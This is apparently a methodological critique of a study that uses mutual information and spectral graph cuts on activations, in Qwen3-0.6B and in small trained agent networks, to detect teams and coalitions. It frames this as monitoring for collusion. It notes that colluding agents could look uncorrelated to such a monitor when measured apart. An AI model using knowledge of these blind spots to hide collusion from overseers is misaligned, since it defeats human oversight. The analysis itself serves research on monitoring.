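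The equivalent test for teams would be whether "Alice" is closer to "Alpha" than to "Beta" in that subspace, and likewise for the other three names. This tests the link between a person and a team directly, whereas comparing Alice with Bob could pick up anything the two have in common. It works only when the prompt labels the teams. For implied teams, the researcher would need a probe for a relation such as "works with".

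Feng and colleagues trained their probes on simple English templates, and the probes also worked on short stories and Spanish translations. Stories and translations are a better test than another template because they change the wording around each name. The probes also recovered what the text stated in three situations where the model's answers did not reflect it, including cases of gender bias. A model might therefore give a wrong answer about Alice's team while its activations still encode the correct team.

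Dai and colleagues tried their method on a text of the kind used to test for gender bias. The text places a nurse in Singapore and a CEO in Canada, then says that the person in Singapore is male and the person in Canada is female. From the activation at the word for a person's gender, they identified the right person with 95% accuracy when the text matched the stereotype and 94% when it contradicted it. Adjacency cannot easily explain this result, because the job and the gender are in different sentences. Order of mention still could, because the genders come in the same order as the jobs. A team test should therefore give later facts about the people in a different order from the one that introduced them.

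Results also depend on which part of the activation a researcher reads. Dawlah and colleagues tested a small part that other researchers had proposed translating into words to show what a model is processing. For the doctor and lawyer sentences, a probe on this part identified roles with 57% to 59% accuracy at the last token. A probe on a random part of the same size did slightly better, and one on the full activation reached about 98%. A tool that turns activations into words might therefore return "team", "Alice" and "Carol" without showing whether Alice and Carol are on the same team.

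### Choosing the layer

Binding information tends to be easiest to find in the middle layers, but the range varies with the model and the kind of information. The order of the boxes was clearest at layer 8 of 32 in Llama2-7B. In Llama3-8B-Instruct, which also has 32 layers, Dai and colleagues found their grid most clearly in about layers 10 to 20, with a peak near layer 15. In Gemma-2-2b-it, which has 26 layers, *Mixing Mechanisms* located positional and lexical information at the linked words in layers 12 to 19, but reflexive pointers in layers 6 to 12.

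Layer 14 of 28 is a reasonable first choice on this evidence. If Qwen3-0.6B follows the same pattern as Gemma-2-2b-it, however, that layer is late for a pointer from Bob to Alice and about right for positional information. Layer 14, which Berg and colleagues chose, might then favour positional information, the kind of signal that is hardest to tell apart from team membership. They tested no other layer, so their results can't show whether it does.

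A better test would read all 28 layers, along with the vectors that enter the first one. Those starting vectors depend only on the token, because attention has not yet acted. If the names are properly shuffled, no pair of roles should consistently look more alike than another in these vectors. If the same split keeps appearing there, the shuffle or the analysis is wrong.

Reading every layer also creates more chances to get the right answer by luck. Suppose the method always returned one of the three even splits at random. At a single layer, it would have a 1 in 243 chance of returning the correct split for all five sets of prompts. If the 28 layers were independent, the chance of this in at least one layer would be about 11%. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the true figure would be lower, but picking the best layer after seeing the results would still exaggerate the evidence. The experimenter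 can avoid this by choosing the layer with one set of prompts, testing it on new ones and publishing the results for every layer.

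## Measuring the grouping with mutual information and a graph cut

Once the layer and a token for each person are fixed, every prompt yields four activations, one per person. Berg and colleagues asked which of these activations change together from one prompt to the next, rather than which look alike within a single prompt. They first reduced 200 prompts to six numbers, one for each pair of people, and then looked for the split of the four people into two groups with the weakest links between them.

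Below, A and B stand for the first team's two members, and C and D for the second team's. Alice, Bob, Carol and Dave fill these roles in the example sentences.

### From 200 prompts to a four-by-four matrix

1. Run the model on the 200 prompts of one condition and store the activation for each role. Each role now has a table with 200 rows, one per prompt, and 1,024 columns. The paper calls each column a neuron.
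2. Sort the 200 values of a neuron into eight bins with equal numbers of prompts, about 25 in each.
3. Take one neuron from role $i$ and one from role $j$, count how many prompts fall into each of the 64 combinations of bins, and compute the mutual information.
4. Repeat this for a random sample of neuron pairs and average the results. The average is the entry $M_{ij}$.
5. Fill in all six pairs of roles. The matrix $M$ is symmetric, and its diagonal is zero.

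The mutual information in step 3 is

$$\hat I(X;Y)=\sum_{u=1}^{8}\sum_{v=1}^{8}\hat p_{uv}\,\ln\frac{\hat p_{uv}}{\hat p_u\,\hat p_v}$$

where $\hat p_{uv}$ is the share of prompts in bin $u$ of the first neuron and bin $v$ of the second, and $\hat p_u$ and $\hat p_v$ are the shares in each bin separately. If the two neurons vary independently, the true value is zero. If one neuron's bin always determines the other's, the value is $\ln 8 \approx 2.08$ nats.

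Each bin holds the same number of prompts because activations in Qwen3-0.6B have skewed distributions. Bins of equal width would put most prompts into a few bins. Berg and colleagues did use equal widths for the small trained networks in the other half of their paper.

Anyone repeating the test has to decide how many neuron pairs to sample. The paper's text gives 32 for each pair of roles, but its formula averages over every combination of 32 neurons from one role with 32 from the other, or 1,024 pairs. Both samples are small compared with the 1,048,576 possible pairs. Random sampling also dilutes a signal concentrated in a few neurons. If a tenth of the neurons at each name carried information about the team, only about one sampled pair in a hundred would have it in both neurons. A small entry in $M$ therefore doesn't rule out information that a more targeted measurement would find easily.

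The entries are also not good estimates of how much information two whole activations share. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) concluded that in networks without internal randomness, binned mutual information does not accurately estimate the true mutual information but is still useful for tracking how activations cluster. Qwen3-0.6B has no internal randomness when it processes a prompt, so an entry of $M$ is best treated as an index, comparable only with entries computed from the same bins and number of prompts.

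### What has to vary for the method to work

Mutual information measures only what varies across prompts. If the model put an identical "first team" mark on A and B in every prompt, the mark would add nothing to $M$, however clearly the model represented the teams, because the mutual information between two constants is zero.

Suppose the mark depends on which team the text mentions first, and that this order varies between texts. When the order changes, the mark flips for all four roles at once. Knowing A's mark then reveals B's, which is the same, and also C's and D's, which are the opposite. Every entry of $M$ rises by about the same amount, so there is still no split to find.

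Teammates will depend on each other more than on the other two only if they share something that varies separately for each team. This could be a trace of the teammate's name, since the names change from prompt to prompt. It could also be a team label, if the experimenter drew each team's label independently from a long list ("Team Falcon", "Team Harbour") instead of always using Alpha and Beta. Drawing labels this way would give the method a fair chance of detecting a representation of the team itself. With fixed labels, a consistent split along team lines more probably comes from traces of names or from wording specific to one team's clause.

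### Cutting the graph

The second stage treats $M$ as a network in which the four roles are nodes and each entry is the strength of a link. The degree of a node is the sum of its links, $d_i=\sum_j M_{ij}$. For a split into two sides $P$ and $Q$, the cut is the total strength of the links between them, and the volume of a side is the sum of its degrees:

$$\mathrm{cut}(P,Q)=\sum_{i\in P}\sum_{j\in Q}M_{ij},\qquad \mathrm{vol}(P)=\sum_{i\in P}d_i$$

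Choosing the split with the smallest cut sounds natural but works badly. As von Luxburg (2007), in *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering*, explains, it often just separates one node from all the others, because a single node has few links to cut. The normalised cut penalises this by dividing by the volumes:

$$\mathrm{Ncut}(P,Q)=\frac{\mathrm{cut}(P,Q)}{\mathrm{vol}(P)}+\frac{\mathrm{cut}(P,Q)}{\mathrm{vol}(Q)}$$

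In a large network nobody can check every split, so spectral clustering solves an easier problem. It gives each node a real number instead of a side. The numbers come from the normalised Laplacian,

$$L=I-D^{-1/2}MD^{-1/2}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $D$ has the degrees on its diagonal. For any vector $f$ with one number per node, let $g_i=f_i/\sqrt{d_i}$. Then

$$f^{\top}Lf=\sum_{i<j}M_{ij}\,(g_i-g_j)^2$$

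This sum is small when strongly linked nodes have similar numbers, after adjusting for their degrees. A vector proportional to the square roots of the degrees gives the smallest possible sum, zero, but its entries all have the same sign, so it doesn't divide the nodes. The Fiedler vector, $v_2$, has the smallest sum among unit vectors orthogonal to that one. It is the eigenvector of $L$ with the second-smallest eigenvalue. Nodes with positive entries in $v_2$ go on one side of the cut, and nodes with negative entries go on the other.

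*When Wholes Resist Decomposition* (Bailey and Schneider, 2026) applied this procedure to simulated oscillators before Bailey, Schneider and Berg applied it to a language model. The earlier work sought a single number for how well a whole system resists being divided. The later paper focuses more on who ends up on each side of the division.

Von Luxburg warns that solving the easier problem does not guarantee a good solution to the original one. For one family of ladder-shaped graphs with some rungs missing, the best split cuts two links, but one form of spectral clustering always cuts the ladder lengthwise, through every remaining rung. With four people, a researcher can avoid this risk by computing the normalised cut for all seven splits, picking the smallest and checking how close the next smallest is.

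### R, S and the cross-cut share

Three numbers summarise the result. The within/across ratio compares average links:

$$R=\frac{\text{average } M_{ij} \text{ for pairs on the same side}}{\text{average } M_{ij} \text{ for pairs on different sides}}$$

The cross-cut share, which the paper calls $\Phi_{\text{spectral}}$, is the fraction of all pairwise mutual information that crosses the split:

$$\Phi=\frac{\mathrm{cut}(P,Q)}{\sum_{i<j}M_{ij}}$$

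For the team-separation score, the researcher picks the two teams to test and averages the Fiedler vector's entries over the members of each. With $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ for the two averages, the score is

$$S=|\mu_1-\mu_2|$$

For an even split of four people, two pairs lie within the sides and four lie across, so $\Phi=2/(R+2)$ and the cross-cut share adds no information to $R$. It can also mislead when the sides differ in size. If all six links are equal, $\Phi$ is 0.667 for two against two and 0.5 for one against three, although neither split is meaningful. Bailey and Schneider note more generally that in a nearly uniform graph the statistic partly reflects how balanced the split is.

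When $R$ is computed on the split that the algorithm found, it tends to be slightly above 1 even for pure noise, because the algorithm selects weak links to cut. Computing $R$ on the teams in the text avoids this bias because those teams are fixed in advance.

With two teams of two, $S$ is the absolute cosine of the angle between the Fiedler vector and the direction $(1,1,-1,-1)$. It is 1 when the two are parallel and 0 when they are perpendicular. The calculation does not use the size of the difference between the links.

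### Two teams of equal strength

Suppose that the two members of each team share a dependence of $a$ and that members of different teams share $b$:

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}0&a&b&b\\a&0&b&b\\b&b&0&a\\b&b&a&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Every degree is $a+2b$. Besides zero, the Laplacian has the eigenvalue

$$\frac{4b}{a+2b}\quad\text{with eigenvector}\quad\tfrac12(1,1,-1,-1)$$

and, twice, the eigenvalue $(2a+2b)/(a+2b)$, whose eigenvectors separate teammates. The first of these is smaller whenever $a$ is greater than $b$. In that case the Fiedler vector is exactly $\tfrac12(1,1,-1,-1)$, the signs give the correct teams, and $S=1$.

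The size of the gap between $a$ and $b$ does not affect $S$. Berg and colleagues report a ratio of 1.086 for their two-team prompts, and $a=1.086b$ is enough for a perfect split with $S=1$. The cross-cut share is then 0.648, compared with 0.667 when there is no structure. If $a$ were ten times $b$, the share would fall to 0.167, but $S$ would still be 1.

In real data $S$ falls short of 1 because sampling noise makes the six entries differ, which tilts the Fiedler vector. The tilt depends on the size of the noise relative to $a-b$. Averaging over more prompts or more neuron pairs reduces the noise, so it can push $S$ towards 1 without increasing the difference between teammates and others. A high $S$ therefore shows that the Fiedler vector points in a stable direction, but it doesn't measure the strength of the effect. $R$ does, and the six entries are a better measure still.

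A single high score can also easily occur by chance. If the Fiedler vector pointed in a random direction at right angles to $(1,1,1,1)$, $S$ would be equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, and one set of prompts in ten would score above 0.9. High scores should be even more common for a nearly uniform graph of four nodes, because small random differences between the six entries tend to push the vector towards one of the three even splits. Chance is unlikely, however, to produce the same split repeatedly across sets of prompts.

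### One pair and two people left over

In the interaction-only prompts, A works with C while B and D each work alone. Suppose the dependence between A and C is $a$ and the dependence between every other pair is $b$. The predicted split then has an average dependence across the cut of $b$, the same as the splits that isolate B or D, as in the earlier example.

The normalised cut gives one split a lower value than the rest because the strong link raises the volume of whichever side contains A and C. The table gives the values for both worked cases, with $a$ set to match the ratios that Berg and colleagues report.

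| Split | Two teams, $a=1.086b$ | One pair, $a=1.38b$ |
|---|---|---|
| The predicted one | 1.296 | 1.258 |
| B or D alone | 1.333 | 1.307 |
| A or C alone | 1.333 | 1.360 |
| Either of the other even splits | 1.352 | 1.373 |

For any $a$ above $b$, the procedure puts A and C on one side and B and D on the other. With $a=1.38b$, $S$ for that split is 0.9996. So getting the predicted split every time does not support the earlier inference that Bob's and Dave's activations probably had something in common. The inference would hold for the unnormalised Laplacian, $D-M$, whose second and third eigenvalues really are tied, at $4b$.

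The two left over can be the least connected pair. If $a$ stays at $1.38b$ and the dependence between B and D drops to $0.85b$, below that of every other pair, the predicted split still has the lowest cut value, at 1.293 against 1.297 for the next best split. B and D then depend on each other less than on A or C, so they don't meet the paper's definition of a coalition, but the cut still groups them together.

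The ratio in this case averages one strong pair with one ordinary pair:

$$R=\frac{(a+b)/2}{b}$$

A single coupled pair with $a=1.38b$ is enough to explain the paper's ratio of 1.19 for these prompts, the highest in the language-model experiments. Checking whether B and D form a second group requires comparing $M_{BD}$ with the four links across the cut. Publishing the six entries for each set of prompts would answer the question directly and take only one line per set.

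### Dependence that has nothing to do with groups

Several features of the procedure raise all the entries of $M$, whatever the text describes.

One is the shuffling of names. No name can fill two roles at once, so every pair of roles shares the $\ln 4-\ln 3=0.288$ nats calculated earlier. How much of this reaches $M$ depends on how well a single neuron's activation, sorted into eight bins, identifies the name. It does so imperfectly, and processing cannot add information, so this exclusion contributes at most 0.288 nats.

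Shuffling the order of the teams has a similar effect. Each activation partly reflects whether its name came early or late in the text, and in a two-team prompt the position of one role determines the positions of the other three. This can add as much as $\ln 2\approx0.69$ nats to the mutual information between a pair of activations. Varying the template adds more, because all four activations respond to the shared wording.

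The last contribution comes from counting. Even if two neurons are independent, 200 prompts will never spread perfectly evenly over 64 cells, and any unevenness looks like dependence. Bâ (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information*, derives the size of the error from the identity $I=H(X)+H(Y)-H(X,Y)$, where $H$ is entropy, the uncertainty about a variable. An entropy estimated from $n$ samples over $k$ categories is too low by about $(k-1)/2n$. The joint entropy has the most categories and so the largest error, and it enters with a minus sign. For $r$ and $s$ bins this leaves

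$$\text{bias}\approx\frac{(r-1)(s-1)}{2n}=\frac{7\times7}{400}\approx0.12\text{ nats}$$

Averaging over more neuron pairs does not help, because the error has the same sign for all of them. Bâ also connects this error to a standard test of independence. For independent variables, $2n\hat I$ approximately follows a chi-square distribution with $(r-1)(s-1)$ degrees of freedom. Here, a pair of unrelated neurons would typically have an estimated mutual information of 0.12 nats, give or take 0.025, and the test would reject independence at the 5% level only if the estimate exceeded about 0.17.

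Bailey and Schneider saw this floor in their own simulations. Their uncoupled oscillators still produced a moderate cross-cut share, which they attributed to short windows, coarse bins and accidental alignments. They used ten time steps and three bins, for which the same formula gives 0.2 nats.

The floor of 0.12 assumes 200 independent samples from a wide variety of texts. Repeated texts don't count as new samples, because the model computes identical activations for them. Two unrelated neurons then repeat their values together, which looks like dependence. A template with four names and two team orders has only 48 distinct versions, so if all 200 prompts came from one such template, the floor could exceed half a nat.

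Adding the same constant $c$ to every entry leaves the split and $S$ unchanged in the two-team case, but it pulls the ratio towards 1:

$$R=\frac{a+c}{b+c}$$

Suppose that the dependence is 0.10 nats between teammates and 0.05 nats between members of different teams, a true ratio of 2, and that the contributions are additive.

| Constant added to every entry | $c$ | Measured $R$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.00 |
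| Binning bias | 0.12 | 1.29 |
| Binning bias and the full effect of four names | 0.41 | 1.11 |
| The same, plus the full effect of team order | 1.10 | 1.04 |

The relation between teammates could therefore be much stronger than a ratio of 1.086 suggests. If four-fifths of $b$ were baseline, subtracting that amount from both $a$ and $b$ would give a ratio of 1.43. But since any $a$ above $b$ produces a perfect split, a baseline only slightly higher for teammates than for others would also produce one, even if the model did not represent the teams. An obvious possible cause of such a difference is that teammates' names stand next to each other.

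### Reducing the baseline

The effect of the names is the easiest to shrink. Drawing two names without replacement from a pool of $m$ produces a mutual information of

$$\ln m-\ln(m-1)$$

which is 0.051 nats for 20 names and 0.010 for 100. (The same quantity is the relative entropy between drawing two names without and with replacement; *Relative entropy bounds for sampling with and without replacement* (2024) bounds it for the general case of coloured balls in an urn.) An experimenter can remove it altogether by giving each role its own list of names and drawing from the four lists independently. The lists should then rotate between sets of prompts, in case one of them happens to contain unusual names. A larger pool also multiplies the number of distinct texts.

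The simplest remedy for the binning bias is to subtract it. Bâ recommends the corrected estimate for samples of up to 200. In a simulated insurance portfolio, the true mutual information between a driver's age and claim severity was 0.0097 nats, but the expected error with 100 drivers was 0.03 nats, about three times as large.

The correction is only a first approximation, however, and needs enough samples in each cell. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) tried it on activation patterns of neural networks. In well-filled tables, the correction removed 0.114 bits on average, less than the estimates varied between training runs. In sparse tables, it removed 3.739 bits and often pushed the result below zero, which is impossible for mutual information. Two hundred prompts over 64 cells give only about three per cell. Using four bins instead of eight would raise that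 to 12.5 and cut the bias to 0.02 nats, but would measure each neuron more coarsely.

A permutation baseline is an alternative to the formula. The researcher shuffles one role's activations across prompts, so that B's activation from one prompt is paired with C's from another, and recomputes $M$. Any mutual information that remains is an artefact of estimation. When comparing clusterings, raw mutual information tends to rise with the number of clusters. *FastAMI* (2023) describes the standard correction, which subtracts the average over random permutations that keep the cluster sizes fixed. The scikit-learn library, which Berg and colleagues used for their bins, provides this as *adjusted_mutual_info_score*. The function also rescales the result so that identical groupings score 1, but with equal-sized bins the rescaling is the same for every pair and cancels out of $R$.

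Corrected entries can be slightly negative, but the graph cut assumes non-negative links. It is therefore safer to find the split with the original matrix and use the corrected one for the ratio.

The right shuffle depends on what the researcher wants to rule out. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) used two shuffles on groups of interacting models. One scrambled the agents' identities, and the other shifted each agent's record in time, which preserved its individual behaviour but broke its alignment with the rest. A complete shuffle across prompts removes all dependence, including the dependence that comes from names, team order and templates, so real data will score above that baseline even if the model ignores the teams.

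In *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Papadopoulos and Psannis (2026) tested for influence between pairs of learning agents taken from separate runs, which had never interacted. All the agents explored less as training went on, and because of this shared trend, a test based on complete shuffles detected influence in 100% of pairs in one game and 99.95% in the other. When they shuffled only within blocks of training time, which preserved the trend, the rates fell to 5.25% and 5.50%, about what a test at the 5% level should give. With four learners in the first game, however, block shuffling still gave false positives for 9.80% of unconnected pairs.

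For the team prompts, each block could contain the prompts with the same assignment of names to roles. With 200 prompts and 24 assignments, that gives about eight prompts per block. Shuffling within blocks preserves the dependence due to the names and removes the rest. If the shuffled data give the same split and the same $R$ as the real data, the names alone account for the grouping. B's activation could then contain some information about the adjacent name, or it could store who B's teammate is, and shuffling can't distinguish between these explanations. Blocks with the same template and team order would test for shared wording in the same way.

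### Other estimators

*Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman, 2025) recommends a check that works with any estimator. It consists of splitting the data into two, three or more equal parts, estimating the mutual information in each part, and seeing how the result depends on sample size. If the estimates lie on a straight line when plotted against the number of parts, extending the line to zero parts gives the estimate for unlimited data. If they curve, the estimate should be reported as failed. For example, suppose an entry of $M$ is 0.40 nats with all 200 prompts and averages 0.52 nats across two halves of 100. The line then gives 0.28 nats at zero parts, so the binning bias in the 200-prompt estimate is 0.12 nats.

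The same paper examines estimators that use whole vectors instead of single neurons. For variables with a joint normal distribution, mutual information depends only on the canonical correlations $\rho_k$, the correlations between the best-matched directions in the two vectors:

$$I=-\tfrac12\sum_k\ln(1-\rho_k^2)$$

This requires many more samples than dimensions. With 200 prompts and 1,024 dimensions, a linear method can find perfect correlations in noise, so a researcher would first have to reduce each activation to a few components. Nearest-neighbour methods, which Berg and colleagues mention as an alternative to bins, are often inaccurate beyond about ten dimensions.

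Estimators that train a neural network can do better if only a few hidden variables produce the dependence. Abdelaleem and colleagues recovered a true value of 4 bits almost exactly from 256 samples of 500-dimensional data, because only ten hidden variables linked the two sides. When the same 4 bits were spread across 500 hidden variables, about 100,000 samples were not enough. It is unknown which case is closer to four names in a prompt, though the small number of names and templates suggests the first.

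A more sensitive estimator would also pick up more of the baseline. The whole activation vector at "Bob" identifies the name almost perfectly, so with a pool of four names the estimate would include the full 0.288 nats of baseline, only part of which appears in single-neuron estimates. Anyone who switches to whole vectors should enlarge the name pool first.

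## What the test found in Qwen3-0.6B

For each condition, Berg and colleagues ran the procedure on five sets of 200 prompts, using a different prompt seed for each set. The cut separated the two pairs in all five sets when the text described two pairs of people, but its position varied between sets when the text described a single team.

In the table, A and B are again the first team, and C and D are the second. An R of 1 means no structure, and an S of 1 means the Fiedler vector lines up exactly with the split in the second column.

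| Prompts | Split scored | Sets in which the cut matched | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two labelled teams | A, B / C, D | 5 of 5 | 1.086 | 0.944 |
| One team | A, B / C, D | 1 of 5 | 1.004 | 0.303 |
| Implied teams | A, B / C, D | 5 of 5 | 1.075 | 0.941 |
| Implied single team | A, B / C, D | 0 of 5 | 1.009 | 0.253 |
| Reassignment, new teams | A, D / B, C | 5 of 5 | not given | 0.972 |
| Reassignment, old teams | A, B / C, D | 0 of 5 | not given | 0.221 |
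| Aligned, by label | A, B / C, D | 5 of 5 | 1.16 | 0.94 |
| Aligned, other split | A, C / B, D | 0 of 5 | 0.98 | 0.05 |
| Dissociated, by label | A, B / C, D | 5 of 5 | 1.15 | 0.96 |
| Dissociated, by interaction | A, C / B, D | 0 of 5 | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| Interaction-only, by former label | A, B / C, D | 0 of 5 | 0.93 | 0.05 |
| Interaction-only, by interaction | A, C / B, D | 5 of 5 | 1.19 | 0.99 |

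For the two single-team conditions, R seems to describe whichever split the cut returned, so it would be slightly above 1 even for noise.

### Two teams compared with one

S was almost the same in every set for the labelled teams, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.938 to 0.949 for the mean. The one-team scores ranged from about 0 to 0.84. A paired t-test, which compares the two conditions seed by seed, gave t = 3.97 and p = 0.017. The same test on the prompts without labels gave t = 11.94 and p = 0.00028. This t was larger mainly because the gap between the two conditions varied less from seed to seed.

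The ratio of 1.086 can be converted to an absolute difference because the paper also gives the sum of the six entries of the mutual-information matrix. The sum is 2.58 for the labelled teams and 1.13 for the single team, or 0.43 and 0.19 per pair. If these figures are in nats, teammates share about 0.036 nats more than members of different teams. In the one-team prompts, pairs on the same side of the cut share less than 0.001 nats more than pairs on opposite sides. The two-team effect is small, but it is roughly fifty times what the same method finds when the text describes no subgroups, so noise in the estimates is a poor explanation for it.

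Binning alone should add about 0.12 nats to every entry. Subtracting that from the two-team entries raises R from 1.086 to about 1.12, and the full baseline is probably larger.

Berg and colleagues attribute the low ratio to broadly similar overall dependence in both kinds of prompt, but their total for one kind is more than twice their total for the other. They later attribute this difference to the two-team prompts being longer. Shuffling the team order could also have contributed, because it makes all four activations vary together and they describe it only for the two-team prompts.

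The paper gives a second value of R for the labelled teams, 1.16, in its comparison with total mutual information. The aligned prompts have the same ratio, so the figure may have been copied from there by mistake. No revised version appears to have corrected it. If 1.16 is right, teammates share about 0.065 nats more than other pairs, instead of 0.036, but the split is the same.

The unstable cut in the one-team prompts means that the links among the four people are about equal, but they could be equally strong, as in a cohesive team, or equally weak. Berg and colleagues treat it as the proper null result, expected when a model represents the four people as a single cohesive team. Earlier simulations by Bailey and Schneider suggest the more cautious reading. When all their oscillators carried the same signal, the mutual-information matrix was nearly uniform, many cuts were about equally good,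 and the measured value kept changing although the system did not.

The totals suggest that the links are weak. The one-team prompts have the lowest total of the language-model experiments for which the paper gives one, and binning could account for most of that total. Weak links would also fit the example prompt, where "one unified team" comes after the names and so can't affect the activations there. It is safer to say that the method found no subgroups in a list of four names than that the model represented one team.

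The list does provide some evidence for the paper's claim. If each name simply left a trace in the next, a list in the fixed order A, B, C, D should have produced the two-team split fairly reliably, but it did so in only one of the five sets.

### Implied teams

Without team labels, the cut still found the described pairs in all five sets, and R and S were nearly as high as with labels. Berg and colleagues conclude that the model's activations encode relations inferred from the interactions, and that the labelled result does not come from matching keywords.

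The result shows that the split doesn't require labels, but labels may still contribute to it when they are present. The labelled teams could separate because of the words "Alpha" and "Beta", and the implied teams because Alice and Bob share a sentence about a report. This comparison is also not enough to support the conclusion about inferred relations, since the implied-team prompts still tend to put partners' names near each other.

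In the closer comparison, with texts in which all four people interact equally, the cut did not find the two-team split in any set. So verbs and handovers alone are not enough to produce the split, and who interacts with whom matters. But changing who interacts with whom also changes the wording, because a text in which all four people deal with one another has to mention them in more varied combinations than a text about two separate pairs.

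### What the reassignment scores can detect

When the prompts changed the teams to A with D and B with C, the cut followed the new teams in every set. Berg and colleagues report an S of 0.972 for the new teams and 0.221 for the old ones (t = 94.3, p < 10⁻⁷). They take this as a sign that the activations reflect the new teams, with no leftover encoding of the old ones.

The test statistic is less impressive than it looks. Four people can form three even splits, and the directions that correspond to them are at right angles to one another. The squares of the three S scores therefore cannot add up to more than 1:

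$$S_{\text{new}}^2+S_{\text{old}}^2+S_{\text{third}}^2\le 1$$

Because the new teams averaged 0.972, the old teams could not have averaged more than about 0.235. If the new teams score highly in every set, the difference must be large and significant. The same limit applies to the paired tests in the dissociation experiment, whose t values reach 138.5.

S can also miss a leftover encoding of the old teams. Suppose new teammates share a dependence of 1.2, old teammates 1.15 and the other pairs 1.0. The Fiedler vector points exactly along the new split, so S is 1 for the new teams and 0 for the old, even though old teammates still share more dependence than the other pairs. R would detect this, since it is about 1.05 for the old teams. A test of whether a previous alliance lingers in the activations should therefore report R for the old teams or, better, all six pairwise values.

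Looking for the old grouping in earlier layers may not help, even if a prompt gives both groupings. Tang and colleagues tested whether CodeLlama-13B works through successive changes to a box's contents layer by layer. If it did, the earlier contents should have been readable in earlier layers than the final ones, but the researchers found no such sequence.

The first phase of the experiment, which describes the original teams, has an S of 0.944, the same as for the labelled teams. Both values probably come from the same runs, so the first phase shouldn't count as a separate success.

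### Do labels override interactions?

In the dissociation experiment, the cut followed the labels in all five sets when labels and interactions conflicted. Without the labels, it followed the interactions in all five. Berg and colleagues conclude that explicit labels dominate in the model's representations and partly mask the structure that comes from interactions.

There is a simpler explanation for why the labels had more influence than the interactions. If the label sentence comes first and the researchers read the activations at the names in that sentence, the interactions come later in the text and cannot have affected those activations. The paper's description of the method does not rule this out.

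The ratios fit well with the explanation that the interactions came too late to have a visible effect. In the aligned prompts, nothing in the text links A with C or B with D, and the ratio for that split is 0.98. In the dissociated prompts, A and C work closely together, but the ratio is still 0.98. In the interaction-only prompts, it was 1.19. If the model had registered both relations in the dissociated prompts and given the labels more weight, the described collaboration should have raised the ratio at least a little.

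The aligned and dissociated results differ slightly. The totals are 3.59 and 3.49, respectively, and S for the labels is 0.94 and 0.96. Small changes in wording or a different random sample of neurons could produce gaps of that size.

The labels may still dominate. The researchers may have read each name at its last mention, after the model had processed both the label and some of the interaction. In that case, the flat 0.98 would show that the interactions matter little. Two simple experiments would settle this. One is to put the interactions before the labels. If the split then follows the interactions, order of mention explains the original result. If it still follows the labels, the evidence that labels dominate is much stronger. The other experiment is to read all four names in a neutral list at the end of the prompt, where both kinds of information are available.

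Another problem with the claim that labels mask interactions is that it rests on a small difference in R. The interaction-only prompts have the highest ratio in the language-model experiments, 1.19, compared with 1.16 when labels and interactions agree. This difference of 0.03 is weak evidence of masking because changes in wording alone can move R further. The implied-team prompts also describe interactions without labels, but their ratio is only 1.075. The labelled-team and aligned prompts describe the same teams, but their ratios are 1.086 and 1.16.

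The share of all dependence that falls within the two sides of an even split is $R/(R+2)$, and the shares for the three possible splits must add up to 1. For the aligned prompts, the two published ratios therefore imply a ratio of about 0.87 for the remaining split, A and D against B and C. So A depends on C, and B on D, somewhat more than A depends on D and B on C, although the text gives no social reason for this. A and C are probably the first-named members of their teams, and B and D the second. The activations may encode a person's place within the team as well as the team itself, much like the grid of people and relations that Dai and colleagues found in larger models.

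This matters for monitoring because Berg and colleagues advise removing or controlling for labels when looking for coalitions. If the order of the text explains their result, deleting labels addresses the wrong problem, and it would be better to read activations after the relevant events.

### The control with separate agents

The half of the paper on small trained networks includes a control for false alarms, which has an awkward consequence for the four names.

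Berg and colleagues divided twelve agents into three groups. For each group, they created a random linear network with frozen weights that turns eight numbers into one of four actions. They trained every agent separately to copy its group's network. The agents exchanged no messages and earned no rewards for agreeing, but after training, members of the same group chose the same action 98.4% of the time when they received the same input.

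The researchers gave each agent its own random inputs to measure dependence between the agents' activations. The mutual-information matrix was nearly uniform, with an R of 1.01, and the cut did not isolate any of the groups. When they repeated the measurement with the same inputs for all twelve agents, three clear blocks appeared. Berg and colleagues call these blocks spurious because the agents in them had learned the same responses, so common inputs made their activations vary together.

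The paper also compares the cut based on activations with clustering based on the agents' actions. It scores both against the three groups using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for chance. Clustering by behaviour scored 1.000, and the cut based on activations scored 0.217. The paper counts the low score as a success, because clustering by behaviour had suggested coalitions among agents that had never interacted. The contrast is probably a little exaggerated. If the 0.217 comes from a single cut into two parts, even a cut that isolated one group perfectly would have scored only 0.52.

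The near-uniform matrix was also inevitable. Two networks with fixed weights, independent inputs and no exchange of messages have independent activations, whatever their training, so the true mutual information between them is zero. The control therefore shows that the estimator does not produce false blocks where there is no dependence, but not that the method can distinguish real coalitions from mere similarity. Two agents trained to collude would produce the same flat matrix if the researchers measured them this way while they were not communicating.

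The test can't give Alice, Bob, Carol and Dave independent inputs. All four activations come from one prompt, and the later ones depend on the text around the earlier ones. Putting each person in a separate text would remove the described teams that the test is meant to detect. The four-name test therefore always uses shared input, the condition in which the agents produced spurious blocks.

The split between the teams can come from shared text without being spurious, because the shared text in a prompt is what should convey the grouping. Even a model that represented teams perfectly would do so because of its input. But the control with separate agents cannot rule out the rival explanations for the names, because shared wording, a shared clause or a trace of the neighbouring name would all count as common input. The nearest substitutes are texts that keep the wording and change the relations,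 and shuffles that preserve the names and templates. *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (Molinari and Bettineschi, 2026) compares each pair of interacting agents with other pairs that read the same messages. This removes what all the agents have in common, but the method's performance fell to chance when the agents had different roles.

The experiments that did find coalitions among trained agents have a related weakness. In the first, twelve agents earned rewards for matching their group's choices and a bonus for matching a particular partner. The first cut split none of the three groups in four of five runs, and further cuts recovered all six pairs of partners in every run. In the second, two agents swapped groups after 10,000 of 25,000 training episodes. Rewards soon returned to their previous level, but the cut found the new groups in all five runs.

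The test recovered the known structure well. However, members of a group shared input signals that members of other groups did not receive, so some of the dependence could come from those signals, which is the confound the control was built to remove. In the swap, changing an agent's group may also have changed its signals. Giving agents from different groups the same signals, or groupmates different ones, would show whether the cut follows the groups or the signals.

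### The limits that the authors state

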